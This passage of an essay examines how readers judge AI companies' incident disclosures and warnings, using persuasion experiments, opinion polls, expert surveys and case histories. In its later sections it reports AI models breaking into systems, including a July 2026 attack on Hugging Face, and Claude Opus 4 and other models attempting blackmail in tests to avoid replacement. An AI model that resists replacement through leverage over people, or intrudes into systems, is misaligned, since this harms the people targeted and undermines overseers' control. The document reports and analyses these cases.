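In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams presented arguments about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, attributing them to either a convict or a prosecutor. The convict persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter, Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, uses the experiment to illustrate the general rule that people put more trust in speakers who seem to have nothing to gain. The convict is an unusually clear case because it is hard to see how he could benefit from tougher courts.

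*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes in detail a more elaborate experiment that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken ran in 1978. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech for the environmental side. Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties either to environmentalists or to industry. Others learned that the audience was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

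The speech persuaded people more when it went against the lawyer's past ties or the audience's wishes, because otherwise they suspected bias. When an old ally of environmentalists defended the environment, participants thought the lawyer was sincere but one-sided, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. They suspected insincerity, a reporting bias, when the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear.

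Wood then tested whether the effect held when readers disagreed with the speaker. She gave 288 female psychology students an interview in which a fictional student, Jim H., argued about restricting pornography on campus, always against the reader's own view. Some readers had first seen Jim defend or oppose unlimited free speech, while a control group knew nothing about his background. Jim changed more minds when his position on pornography clashed with his earlier stance than when it matched. But neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the study does not show that defying expectations makes a speaker more persuasive than an unknown one, or that meeting them makes a speaker less persuasive.

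The students Jim surprised also remembered fewer of his arguments. Wood's explanation is that they took a shortcut, having less need to study what he said if the evidence was the only plausible reason for his position. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite on topics that mattered more to students, such as their job prospects. People may therefore take the shortcut mainly when they don't much care about the subject, which is probably true of many who see only the headline of an incident report.

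### Which way does danger cut?

Wood tested her premise that readers would find some positions more predictable than others by asking a separate group of 79 students to rate how likely the positions were on a 15-point scale. They rated the expected position at about 12 and the surprising one at about 4. An AI company's warning is hard to place on such a scale.

Psychologists use the term "discounting" for the rule that a statement proves less the more reasons the speaker has for making it other than its being true. Two readers can apply this rule to a company's report of a break-in by its own model and reach different conclusions only because they disagree about what sells AI. A reader who thinks danger drives customers away will conclude that the break-in most likely happened, because reporting it goes against the company's interest, while a reader who thinks danger advertises power will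 take the report as a sales pitch.

Readers' reactions should reverse when the company says something modest. In July 2026, Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques in its break-ins. That remark went against the company's interest if seeming dangerous helps sell AI, and served it if seeming dangerous frightens customers. Anyone who distrusts both alarming and modest statements needs two theories of what the company wants, and should be able to say when each applies.

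A company that proves it means what it says can answer a charge of reporting bias, but not one of knowledge bias. Alexander's point that AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies addresses only the first. People who have spent their careers on the idea that AI will be enormously powerful may sincerely overestimate its power, just as the environmentalists' old ally might sincerely overestimate the harm to the river.

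### Confessing first

Psychologists call revealing your own failure before anyone else does "stealing thunder". *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested the tactic in two mock trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third, the defence lawyer mentioned it first and the prosecutor repeated it. The second trial, with 148 students, was a negligence case in which the damaging fact concerned the plaintiff's main witness. In both trials, disclosing the fact first significantly reduced the harm to that side's case, apparently by making that side more credible.

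Later work questioned that explanation. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that mock jurors came to see the evidence itself as less damaging when the defence raised it. This happened even when the defence didn't play the evidence down, and it made no difference whether the other side mentioned it too.

Admitting bad news usually limits the damage but leaves the speaker no better off than if the news had never come out. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) reviews experiments on this, and in most of them speakers did best when nobody revealed the bad news, worse when they revealed it themselves, and worst when someone else did. The exception was an unpublished dating study, in which 70% of participants agreed to go out with someone who admitted to a recent diagnosis of a curable sexually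 transmitted disease, compared with 60% when the subject never came up and 50% when a third party mentioned it.

A company that cares only about its reputation should therefore confess when it expects somebody else to find out. Suppose it would lose 10 units of reputation if it were exposed, 6 if it confessed, and none if the secret held. Confessing is then better only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. An early disclosure may therefore be better evidence of how likely the company thought it was to be caught than of its honesty. Outsiders who can detect incidents can thus also bring about disclosures that look voluntary.

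This pattern fits badly with the hype reading, in which a company gains by publishing. But the experiments involved assaults, scandals and diseases, which don't make anybody look impressive, so they provide little evidence about how people react to an admission that is also a boast.

Two studies extended the idea from courtrooms to organisations. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen had participants read about a company in a crisis. Participants rated the company as more credible when it had broken the news itself, and those who found it more credible also tended to think the crisis less severe. In *Stormy Weather* (2003), Arpan and Pompper had already tried the tactic on journalists, which is a harder test because dealing with public relations staff is part of their job. It raised the spokesperson's credibility with them too, although a journalist who believes a spokesperson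 can still write a damaging story.

OpenAI's July 2026 announcement falls between confession and exposure, because the attack was already public but OpenAI was the first to say whose models were responsible.

### When confession stops working

The benefit seems to depend on the audience not thinking about why the speaker is confessing. In the experiment by Dolnik and colleagues, it vanished once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used the tactic on them. In *Weathering the crisis*, Lee (2016) likewise found that breaking the news first helped companies until participants became aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People who were attached to the brand also judged the confession more kindly, so existing customers may be more forgiving than the general public.

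Critics of AI companies often accuse them of using disclosure as a tactic, as the opposing lawyer accused the defence in the mock trial. When Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's post a masterclass in marketing, she gave readers a reason not to credit the company for candour. The lawyer's accusation was true, but nothing in the result suggests that jurors checked, and it would probably have worked as well against a lawyer who was simply being honest. If so, routinely calling every disclosure a stunt removes part of the reward for disclosing early, which matters least to companies that would rather say nothing.

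How closely people read may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* reports that the tactic reduced guilty verdicts only when conditions kept jurors from thinking hard about the case. Kotowski cites an unpublished study of a political candidate in which the tactic worked better on people who were free to concentrate.

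Kotowski also ran an experiment, which found almost no benefit from confessing. He gave 180 people a scenario set in a courtroom and two set in more personal situations. In one of the personal scenarios, readers rated the speaker's persuasiveness at 67 out of 100 when no bad news came out and 53 when an outsider revealed it. The four groups that read a confession gave ratings between 42 and 48. These were lower than the rating after an outsider's revelation, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

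Two problems with the study limit what this failure shows. The questionnaire ran to 25 pages, and some participants complained about it. More importantly, in the other two scenarios the bad news did the speaker no measurable harm even when an outsider revealed it, so those scenarios couldn't show whether confessing reduces harm. Kotowski's result still challenges the idea that the tactic works reliably in any setting.

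The content of a confession can also affect how much people trust the person confessing. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about Brian, a fictional politician or doctor who had done something wrong. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read that Brian's team had taken money from a prohibited donor. They learned this either from an oversight committee or from Brian himself. In some versions, Brian also explained why he was confessing (to keep the public's trust) or how he had found the problem (through an extensive investigation). These explanations added nothing of substance about the offence, but across all six experiments they made him seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert.

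Companies can easily use this finding, which is a problem for their readers. The students couldn't check whether Brian's investigation had been extensive or had even taken place. A paragraph about a company's commitment to transparency is easy to write, so the reasoning about cheap talk implies that readers should give it little weight, yet it apparently works. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that the explanation can also hurt the wrongdoer, for example if they confess because an employee threatened to go public, or find the problem by luck after neglecting regular checks.

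### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argues that distrust plays a central part in conflicts over risk, and that these conflicts do not come from public ignorance or irrationality. Slovic asked people how 45 hypothetical news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. They rated each event separately, as though it were the only one (Slovic's data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, 1998). Events that damaged trust had much stronger effects than events that built it. Almost the only trust-building event with a large effect was the creation of a local advisory board with legal authority to shut the plant down.

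This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose a well-run plant gets through 99% of years without a serious accident and a badly run one gets through 90%. For someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, a quiet year should raise their confidence that a plant is well run only from 50% to 52%, because badly run plants usually have quiet years too. An accident should lower it from 50% to 9%, and it would then take about 24 quiet years to climb back to 50%.

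The advisory board is different because badly run plants would be much less willing to create one. It resembles the costly signals economists recommend, and it gives outsiders power that managers can't easily take back.

Slovic's study is limited because it asked participants to predict how their trust would change, and people may be bad at predicting this. The good and bad events were also not matched in size, since no good event is exactly as large as falsifying safety records. Finally, the plant was nuclear, and many people already distrusted nuclear power.

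Poortinga and Pidgeon examined that last problem in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), a survey of about 400 people in Britain on genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but mostly because of people's existing attitudes. Opponents of the technology gave bad news more weight, while supporters were much less affected by it. Bad news had the stronger effect in its own right only among people without a firm view.

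Their result suggests that the asymmetry is less general than it appears. If people merely favour news that fits what they already believe, bad news will still seem more powerful than good news among a public that dislikes a technology. Polls show that many people start out suspicious of AI, but Slovic's finding should still apply to AI companies more strongly for some readers than for others. An incident report will probably do the most damage among people who already distrusted the company, who would also give it the least credit for publishing.

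Distrust can also make a danger look larger. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports three experiments that used invented news stories to compare agencies that responded to residents' concerns with agencies that didn't. In the first two, readers perceived a greater risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, although the information about the risk did not change. An AI company that handles a disclosure badly could therefore lose readers' trust and also make them more frightened of the incident. Readers who don't believe the company may well imagine something worse than what it reported.

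### Crying wolf

A common complaint about AI warnings is that the companies have given too many. LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). In each trial, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computerised aid, then decided whether to spend money salting a town's roads before a cold night. If they skipped the salt and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that turned out too warm for ice.

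Both too many and too few false alarms led to worse decisions. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly change whether participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

In the earlier worked example, cutting false alarms from 50% to 10% of quiet quarters made a company's reports far more believable. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that real readers may overlook smaller improvements. The results also support putting numbers in warnings. After a warning that "there is a 10% chance of this happening within a year", a quiet year does little harm to the forecaster's reputation, but readers are more likely to count it as a false alarm if the warning was only that "this could happen".

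The analogy fits incident reports better than warnings about future models. The participants learned the outcome of each trial, so they could work out how reliable the aid was. Nobody can do that yet for a warning about later models, and if a disaster was predicted for later, its absence so far is little evidence that the warning was wrong.

Readers can also mistake the results of a staged test for a forecast. Anthropic's report of blackmail by Claude Opus 4 described what the model did in such a test. Readers who took it for a forecast may wrongly count it as a false alarm because no wave of blackmail followed, and trust the next report less.

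### A chatbot with a warning label

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a situation closer to AI disclosures. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

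One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's banner also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on screen throughout.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11. They also made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. But participants remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of an AI system without reducing its influence on them.

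The results support a weaker version of that conclusion. The stronger labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 for objectivity. Only the objectivity result was statistically significant, but such similar estimates are poor evidence of a real difference. The researchers had said in advance that they would call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15. For both stronger labels, the results are consistent with an improvement of about 0.2 on this measure. The evidence of failure is better for willingness to repair the conflict, where the harshest label had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero.

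For incident disclosures, the fall in trust may matter more than the lack of change in behaviour. Admitting that the chatbot flatters users made it less attractive, whereas hype would be expected to make it more attractive. But flattery doesn't make a chatbot sound powerful, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would also be put off by a more impressive flaw, such as the ability to break into a database.

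Martel and Rand found in a 2024 paper that fact-checkers' warning labels on false content work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite the paper, suggest that sycophancy may be harder to resist because it concerns the user's view of themselves rather than a claim about the outside world. A report that a model broke into a company is a claim about the outside world, so in this respect it is more like the content that fact-checkers label than like sycophancy.

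### Changing only the name on the warning

None of these experiments showed people the same AI warning attributed to different sources. The banner in the sycophancy study had no named author. A direct test would show people one short incident report, randomly attributed to the company that built the model, a rival company, a government institute or the victim.

The experiment would need at least two versions of the incident, one in which the model finds a security flaw that no human had noticed, and one in which it guesses a weak password and nobody reads the alerts for a week. If readers take a dangerous model to be a powerful one, naming the company as the source should make them more sceptical of the first version than of the second. Another group should read about the company without hearing of any incident, because without that comparison researchers can't tell whether disclosure attracts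 customers or only loses fewer of them.

Researchers would also have to find out beforehand what readers think the company wants, as Wood did with Jim's views. Better still, they could vary those beliefs by telling half the participants that customers left after the company's last disclosure and the other half that sales rose. If the first group believes the report more, the old finding about speaking against one's interest applies to AI companies too, and much of the public disagreement over hype would be about whether disclosures hurt or help sales.

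Experiments need to ask readers whether they believe the incident happened, separately from how capable the model seems, how careless the company seems, and whether they would buy the product. A single "credibility" rating would mix these together.

The effects may be small. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per label to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. At that rate, comparing two sources would take 1,400 people, and comparing four would take 2,800. Testing whether the difference between two sources is larger for one version of the incident than for the other would take about 5,600 people, roughly four times as many as comparing the two sources.

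## Surveys: who is trusted to speak about AI danger

Most of the experiments used invented speakers, whereas surveys ask about real organisations, which people may have had years to form an opinion of. In *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*, Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) used survey data to test six hypotheses about what makes people trust a source of information on environmental risk. The data supported the most important hypothesis, that trust depends on whether people think the source knows its subject, is open and honest, and cares. They also found that defying a negative stereotype was key to improving a source's credibility.

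An AI company that people consider clever but secretive should therefore gain more from openness than from further proof of cleverness. An incident report can show both. In July 2026 OpenAI went against the stereotype of a secretive company by naming its own models as the attackers, but it also mentioned their "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which fits the stereotype of a boastful company. We can't tell from the 1997 study which impression would be stronger. The study also related some perceptions to others, and people who like a company for any reason will probably call it honest, expert and caring, so the three factors could be results of trust as well as causes.

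Expertise may be the weakest of the three. In *Communicating about Environmental Risks*, McCallum, Hammond and Covello (1991) surveyed 3,129 residents of six communities that faced risks from toxic substances. The residents saw credibility and expertise as independent, so they could think a source knew a great deal without believing it. This is slightly at odds with the later study, but it makes sense if expertise helps only a source that people already consider honest. Few people doubt that OpenAI knows more than anyone else about what its models did, but that knowledge would also help it mislead them.

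People may believe an interested source more readily when someone else checks its work. *Addressing Risk Perceptions of Low-Dose Radiation Exposure* describes a Canadian survey that asked about sources of information about radiation. In it, 6.5% of respondents distrusted scientists, 11% distrusted the nuclear regulator and 65% distrusted elected officials. Opinions of industry were mixed but leaned towards distrust. In focus groups, participants called the industry biased but said they would find it credible if it had external review or oversight.

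### Low marks for AI companies

Many Americans dislike AI companies, often for reasons that have little to do with incident reports. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes a July survey of battleground congressional districts in which 65% viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably. It also reports that 65% preferred a statement calling AI chief executives "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and saying they use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement.

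That wording combines several accusations, so someone who accepts only one may still agree with the whole statement. Navigator is also a progressive polling project, and battleground districts don't represent the whole country. The AI leaders whose ratings it lists are Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, who were all famous before the current AI boom. Participants in Navigator's focus groups complained that Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos paid too little tax.

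Young adults also distrust AI executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Of the respondents, 69% chose "don't trust" for OpenAI's Sam Altman, 70% for Musk and 71% for Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best of the nine executives, but only 35% trusted him. The scores for Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are so close that respondents may have been judging tech executives as a group.

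The Bentley-Gallup survey covers a much wider set of companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. But these are businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets, and few will ever publish an incident report about a model.

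Most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five "aren't fans" of the AI giants.

When pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI, the companies' rank depends on the other options. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops, the companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. In a Fox News poll of voters on who should oversee AI, the tech industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), while 11% chose the president. The main alternatives in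 that poll were politicians, whom many people also distrust.

The institute campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but its result resembles the Canadian one. People seem to prefer scientists and regulators to companies, and companies to many politicians. If so, an outside assessment of an incident should carry more weight with the public than the company's own post. That would require people to have heard of the assessor and think it independent, and probably few Americans have heard of METR.

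### Distrusting the companies and fearing the technology

Most Americans also think that AI is dangerous, or at least that companies are building it too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). In a CBS News poll published the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

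So the public dislikes AI companies and agrees with their warnings. If Navigator's 65% and AP-NORC's 64% applied to the same population, at least 29% of people would both view the companies unfavourably and think AI is moving too fast.

Distrusting AI companies is consistent with believing that AI is dangerous, unless people learn about the danger mainly from the companies and accept it on trust. Similarly, people can distrust tobacco companies, which are even less popular than AI companies, and believe that smoking kills. The tobacco industry denied the danger for decades, whereas AI companies often announce it, but people can agree with a company's warning without having relied on it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned *The Terminator*.

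Distrust can also add to fear, as it seemed to in Sandman and colleagues' experiments with invented news stories. In the polls, the most distrustful groups are also the most worried, whereas they should be the least worried if distrust made people doubt the danger. Adults under 30 trust businesses' use of AI less than the public as a whole does, and Gallup found that they are more likely to think AI does more harm than good (47% against 39%). Republicans are the most trusting political group, at 35%, and the least alarmed. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats.

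These comparisons between groups don't prove that distrust causes fear, because a general dislike of AI could produce both. Poortinga and Pidgeon similarly found that people's existing attitudes to genetically modified food explained much of their reaction to news about it.

Politicians may influence these opinions more than company reports do. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, widening the gap from 5 points to 22. The two organisations worded their questions differently, which may explain part of the change, but by September President Trump had also publicly opposed slowing AI down.

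### Did the disclosures frighten people?

If companies have talked the public into fear, opinion should shift after a major disclosure. The evidence for a shift after July 2026 is mixed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But Pew also recorded 16% as unsure, while AP-NORC's three main answers accounted for nearly everyone. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 75% chose "too quickly" in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's.

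The question about pace can't rule out an effect from incident reports, because people who already thought in February that AI was moving too fast had no stronger answer to give in September. YouGov reported in September that concerns were rising quickly. But by then people had heard about job losses, data centres and Amodei's call for a slowdown as well as break-ins, so it is hard to attribute the rise to incident reports.

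The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline. It surveyed 1,320 US adults and ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Of those surveyed, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, the worst result for any of the 13 areas in Annenberg's two 2026 surveys. OpenAI's post therefore can't have created these worries, although years of earlier warnings from AI companies may have contributed to them.

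Annenberg had interviewed most of the same people in February and March. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative fell from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Opinion on a particular issue can thus change quickly while the general view of AI stays about the same. To detect the effect of an incident report, a pollster would have to ask about something more closely related to the incident.

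Openness could also make a company less popular at first and more trusted later. *The battle for hearts and minds?*, a study of how companies communicate environmental risks, suggests this "j-curve". Managers reported that open engagement could worsen relations where people had already lost trust, and the study argues that trust can grow in the longer term. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from the managers' own accounts, and an AI company could use the j-curve to excuse almost any drop in trust. To test it, researchers would need to survey people repeatedly about a company that keeps disclosing and one that doesn't.

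### Is the hype reading a popular view?

The pollsters asked whether people like AI companies, trust their executives to act responsibly, or want slower development. They did not ask, in these questions, whether a company's warning was sincere, exaggerated or incomplete, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people judge such warnings and can easily mislead.

YouGov's 13 November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), is about honesty, or at least reliability. But the words "in general" may lead people to consider everything they know about those leaders, including their wealth, their politics and what their products do to jobs. Someone could reasonably rate Altman untrustworthy and still believe that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

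YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), a September question, is closer to the summer's incidents. It covers AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. Because the question is about competence, low confidence could mean that people believed the disclosures. Someone who believed OpenAI's announcement would have good reason to doubt the company's control of its models, while someone who dismissed it as a stunt might see no new reason to worry.

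The same applies to regulatory capture. In an April 2026 Navigator Research survey, 34% of Americans picked tech and AI companies when asked to name up to three industries with too much influence over US politics, and 40% picked oil and gas companies. Those who picked tech may suspect AI companies of wanting weak rules, tax breaks, or strict rules that burden competitors. Only the last of these resembles the reading of safety disclosures as lobbying.

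The AP-NORC poll suggests that roughly a fifth of Americans, at most, hold one version of the hype reading, that companies have invented the danger of losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 call human control an extremely or very important task for government, which someone who thought the danger was invented would have little reason to do. Some of the remaining fifth presumably think the danger is real but minor. Respondents also distinguished between goals, since only about half gave promoting innovation the same rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

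This limit applies only to people who think the danger is fictitious. Any number of people could hold the milder view that AI is dangerous and that companies exaggerate particular incidents because frightening stories sell. Serazio's careful version of the argument and the complaint that OpenAI advertised its models' power while admitting to a break-in are both examples. A large majority might agree with this milder view if pollsters asked.

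My best reading of the evidence would be that the strong version is a minority opinion with a disproportionate share of the commentary.

Academics, security researchers and journalists have made the hype charge most visibly. They read company announcements for a living and have seen many inflated ones. None of the three people Ortutay and Sanders quoted suggested that companies were overstating the danger. One, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting the companies do whatever they want. Three interviews prove very little, but she was objecting to too little control over a real hazard.

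A useful poll would name an incident and ask whether the company's account made it sound more serious than it was, less serious or about right. It would ask separately about the model's abilities and the company's carelessness, and include a "haven't heard of it" option. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI, and many more have presumably never heard of Hugging Face. If pollsters press those people for an opinion, their answers will reflect a general feeling about AI companies rather than a view of the incident.

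### What researchers think

Concern about AI extends well beyond the staff of AI companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a study by the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

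Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Some respondents work for AI companies, and academics also benefit when their field seems important. The survey dates from late 2023, before AI agents could do most of what they did in 2026. It is good evidence that serious concern is common among researchers, but weaker evidence of how common it is. Whether that concern is also evidence against the accusation of lobbying depends on what the companies asked governments to do.

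*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

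The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic terms better, but the lack of concern could instead explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find a danger implausible seldom read the research on it. Even if the 111 participants were a random sample of the field, the 78% figure would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

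Both expert surveys cover what AI might do in the future, so they are much more relevant to warnings than to incident reports. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still think OpenAI misdescribed its own security failure.

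## Case histories: disclosures dismissed as hype

Critics have called many AI disclosures hype. Four of the best known are now old enough that readers can compare what the company claimed with the evidence it published and what others found later, and so judge whether it exaggerated an event or ability. One came from OpenAI in 2019 and three from Anthropic in 2025 and 2026.

The charge of hype often mixes two objections. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic had provided too little evidence for its claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public in April 2026. Perry Metzger, chairman of the policy group Alliance for the Future, objected that the warning was good for business. Test results could answer Khlaaf's objection but not Metzger's. Even if a leaked marketing plan proved Metzger right, it would not show what the model could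 do.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for keeping the full model private and publishing a much smaller one.

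The benchmark scores in the announcement were good evidence that GPT-2 handled language unusually well. OpenAI's warning of danger was a forecast about what other people would do with the model, and the company had no case of misuse to show. Outsiders could test the small version, but MIT Technology Review reported that it was only 8% of the size of the full one, so if it wrote badly, that proved little about the full model.

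OpenAI had no product to launch. It was still a non-profit laboratory, although it set up a for-profit arm the following month and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Any commercial motive would therefore have been to attract investors and staff, not customers.

According to Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing*, some machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the risk to get media attention. Others thought OpenAI had overestimated the model, or pointed out that any well-resourced group could build its own, which would make the refusal to publish a performance. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been easier to generate and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

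In May OpenAI softened its position and began what it called a staged release of larger and larger versions of GPT-2. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported later that year that it had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. Its research partners had found that GPT-2's output could seem as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI also reported that five other groups had meanwhile built the full model themselves. It published the full version in November 2019.

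The lack of misuse seems to support the critics, but only weakly for the period before November, when OpenAI was still withholding the model and most people couldn't misuse it. Precautions taken in response to a warning make it harder to check whether the warning was right. The five copies are better evidence that refusing to release the model was futile, but they don't show that the model was safe, since a dangerous model can also be easy to copy.

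After November anyone could download the full model, and it never became notorious for the harm OpenAI had feared. OpenAI seems to have been right about how well GPT-2 wrote but too pessimistic about what people would do with it. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting misinformation campaigns by people using far stronger models.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test set in a fictional company. According to the system card figures in Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, it did so in 84% of runs when the test described its replacement as sharing its values, and more often when the replacement's values differed. Anthropic also reported that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but the scenario ruled these out.

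Companies normally publish these cards on launch day, so although the timing looks suspicious, it would have been the same whatever the card contained.

David Sacks, who also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, thought the company timed alarming studies to coincide with its launches. In remarks quoted by Entrepreneur Loop, he said Anthropic had prompted the model over 200 times to get the blackmail result, which he called "clearly reverse engineered".

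Sacks's figure of 200 could mean two things. If the testers ran one scenario 200 times, a rate of 84% means about 168 blackmail attempts, too many to be chance. If they rewrote the scenario 200 times until the model attempted blackmail, the 84% applies only to the version that worked and doesn't show how readily models resort to blackmail in general. In the second case Sacks had a good point, but Anthropic had conceded much of it by explaining that it built the scenario to leave the model few options.

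Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers in its study *Agentic Misalignment*. Green reports blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. Explicitly telling Claude not to take harmful actions cut its rate from 96% to 37%. Claude also misbehaved more when it classified the situation as real rather than as a test, so the artificial setting may have reduced the misbehavior.

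These results make it unlikely that the behaviour was specific to one model. They are also poor advertising for Claude, because they show that competitors' models did much the same. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in ordinary use.

### How the conditions fell away

Coverage began leaving out the test's conditions within a day. TechCrunch reported in its headline that Anthropic's new model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. The article explained that the engineers were fictional, but many people read only headlines.

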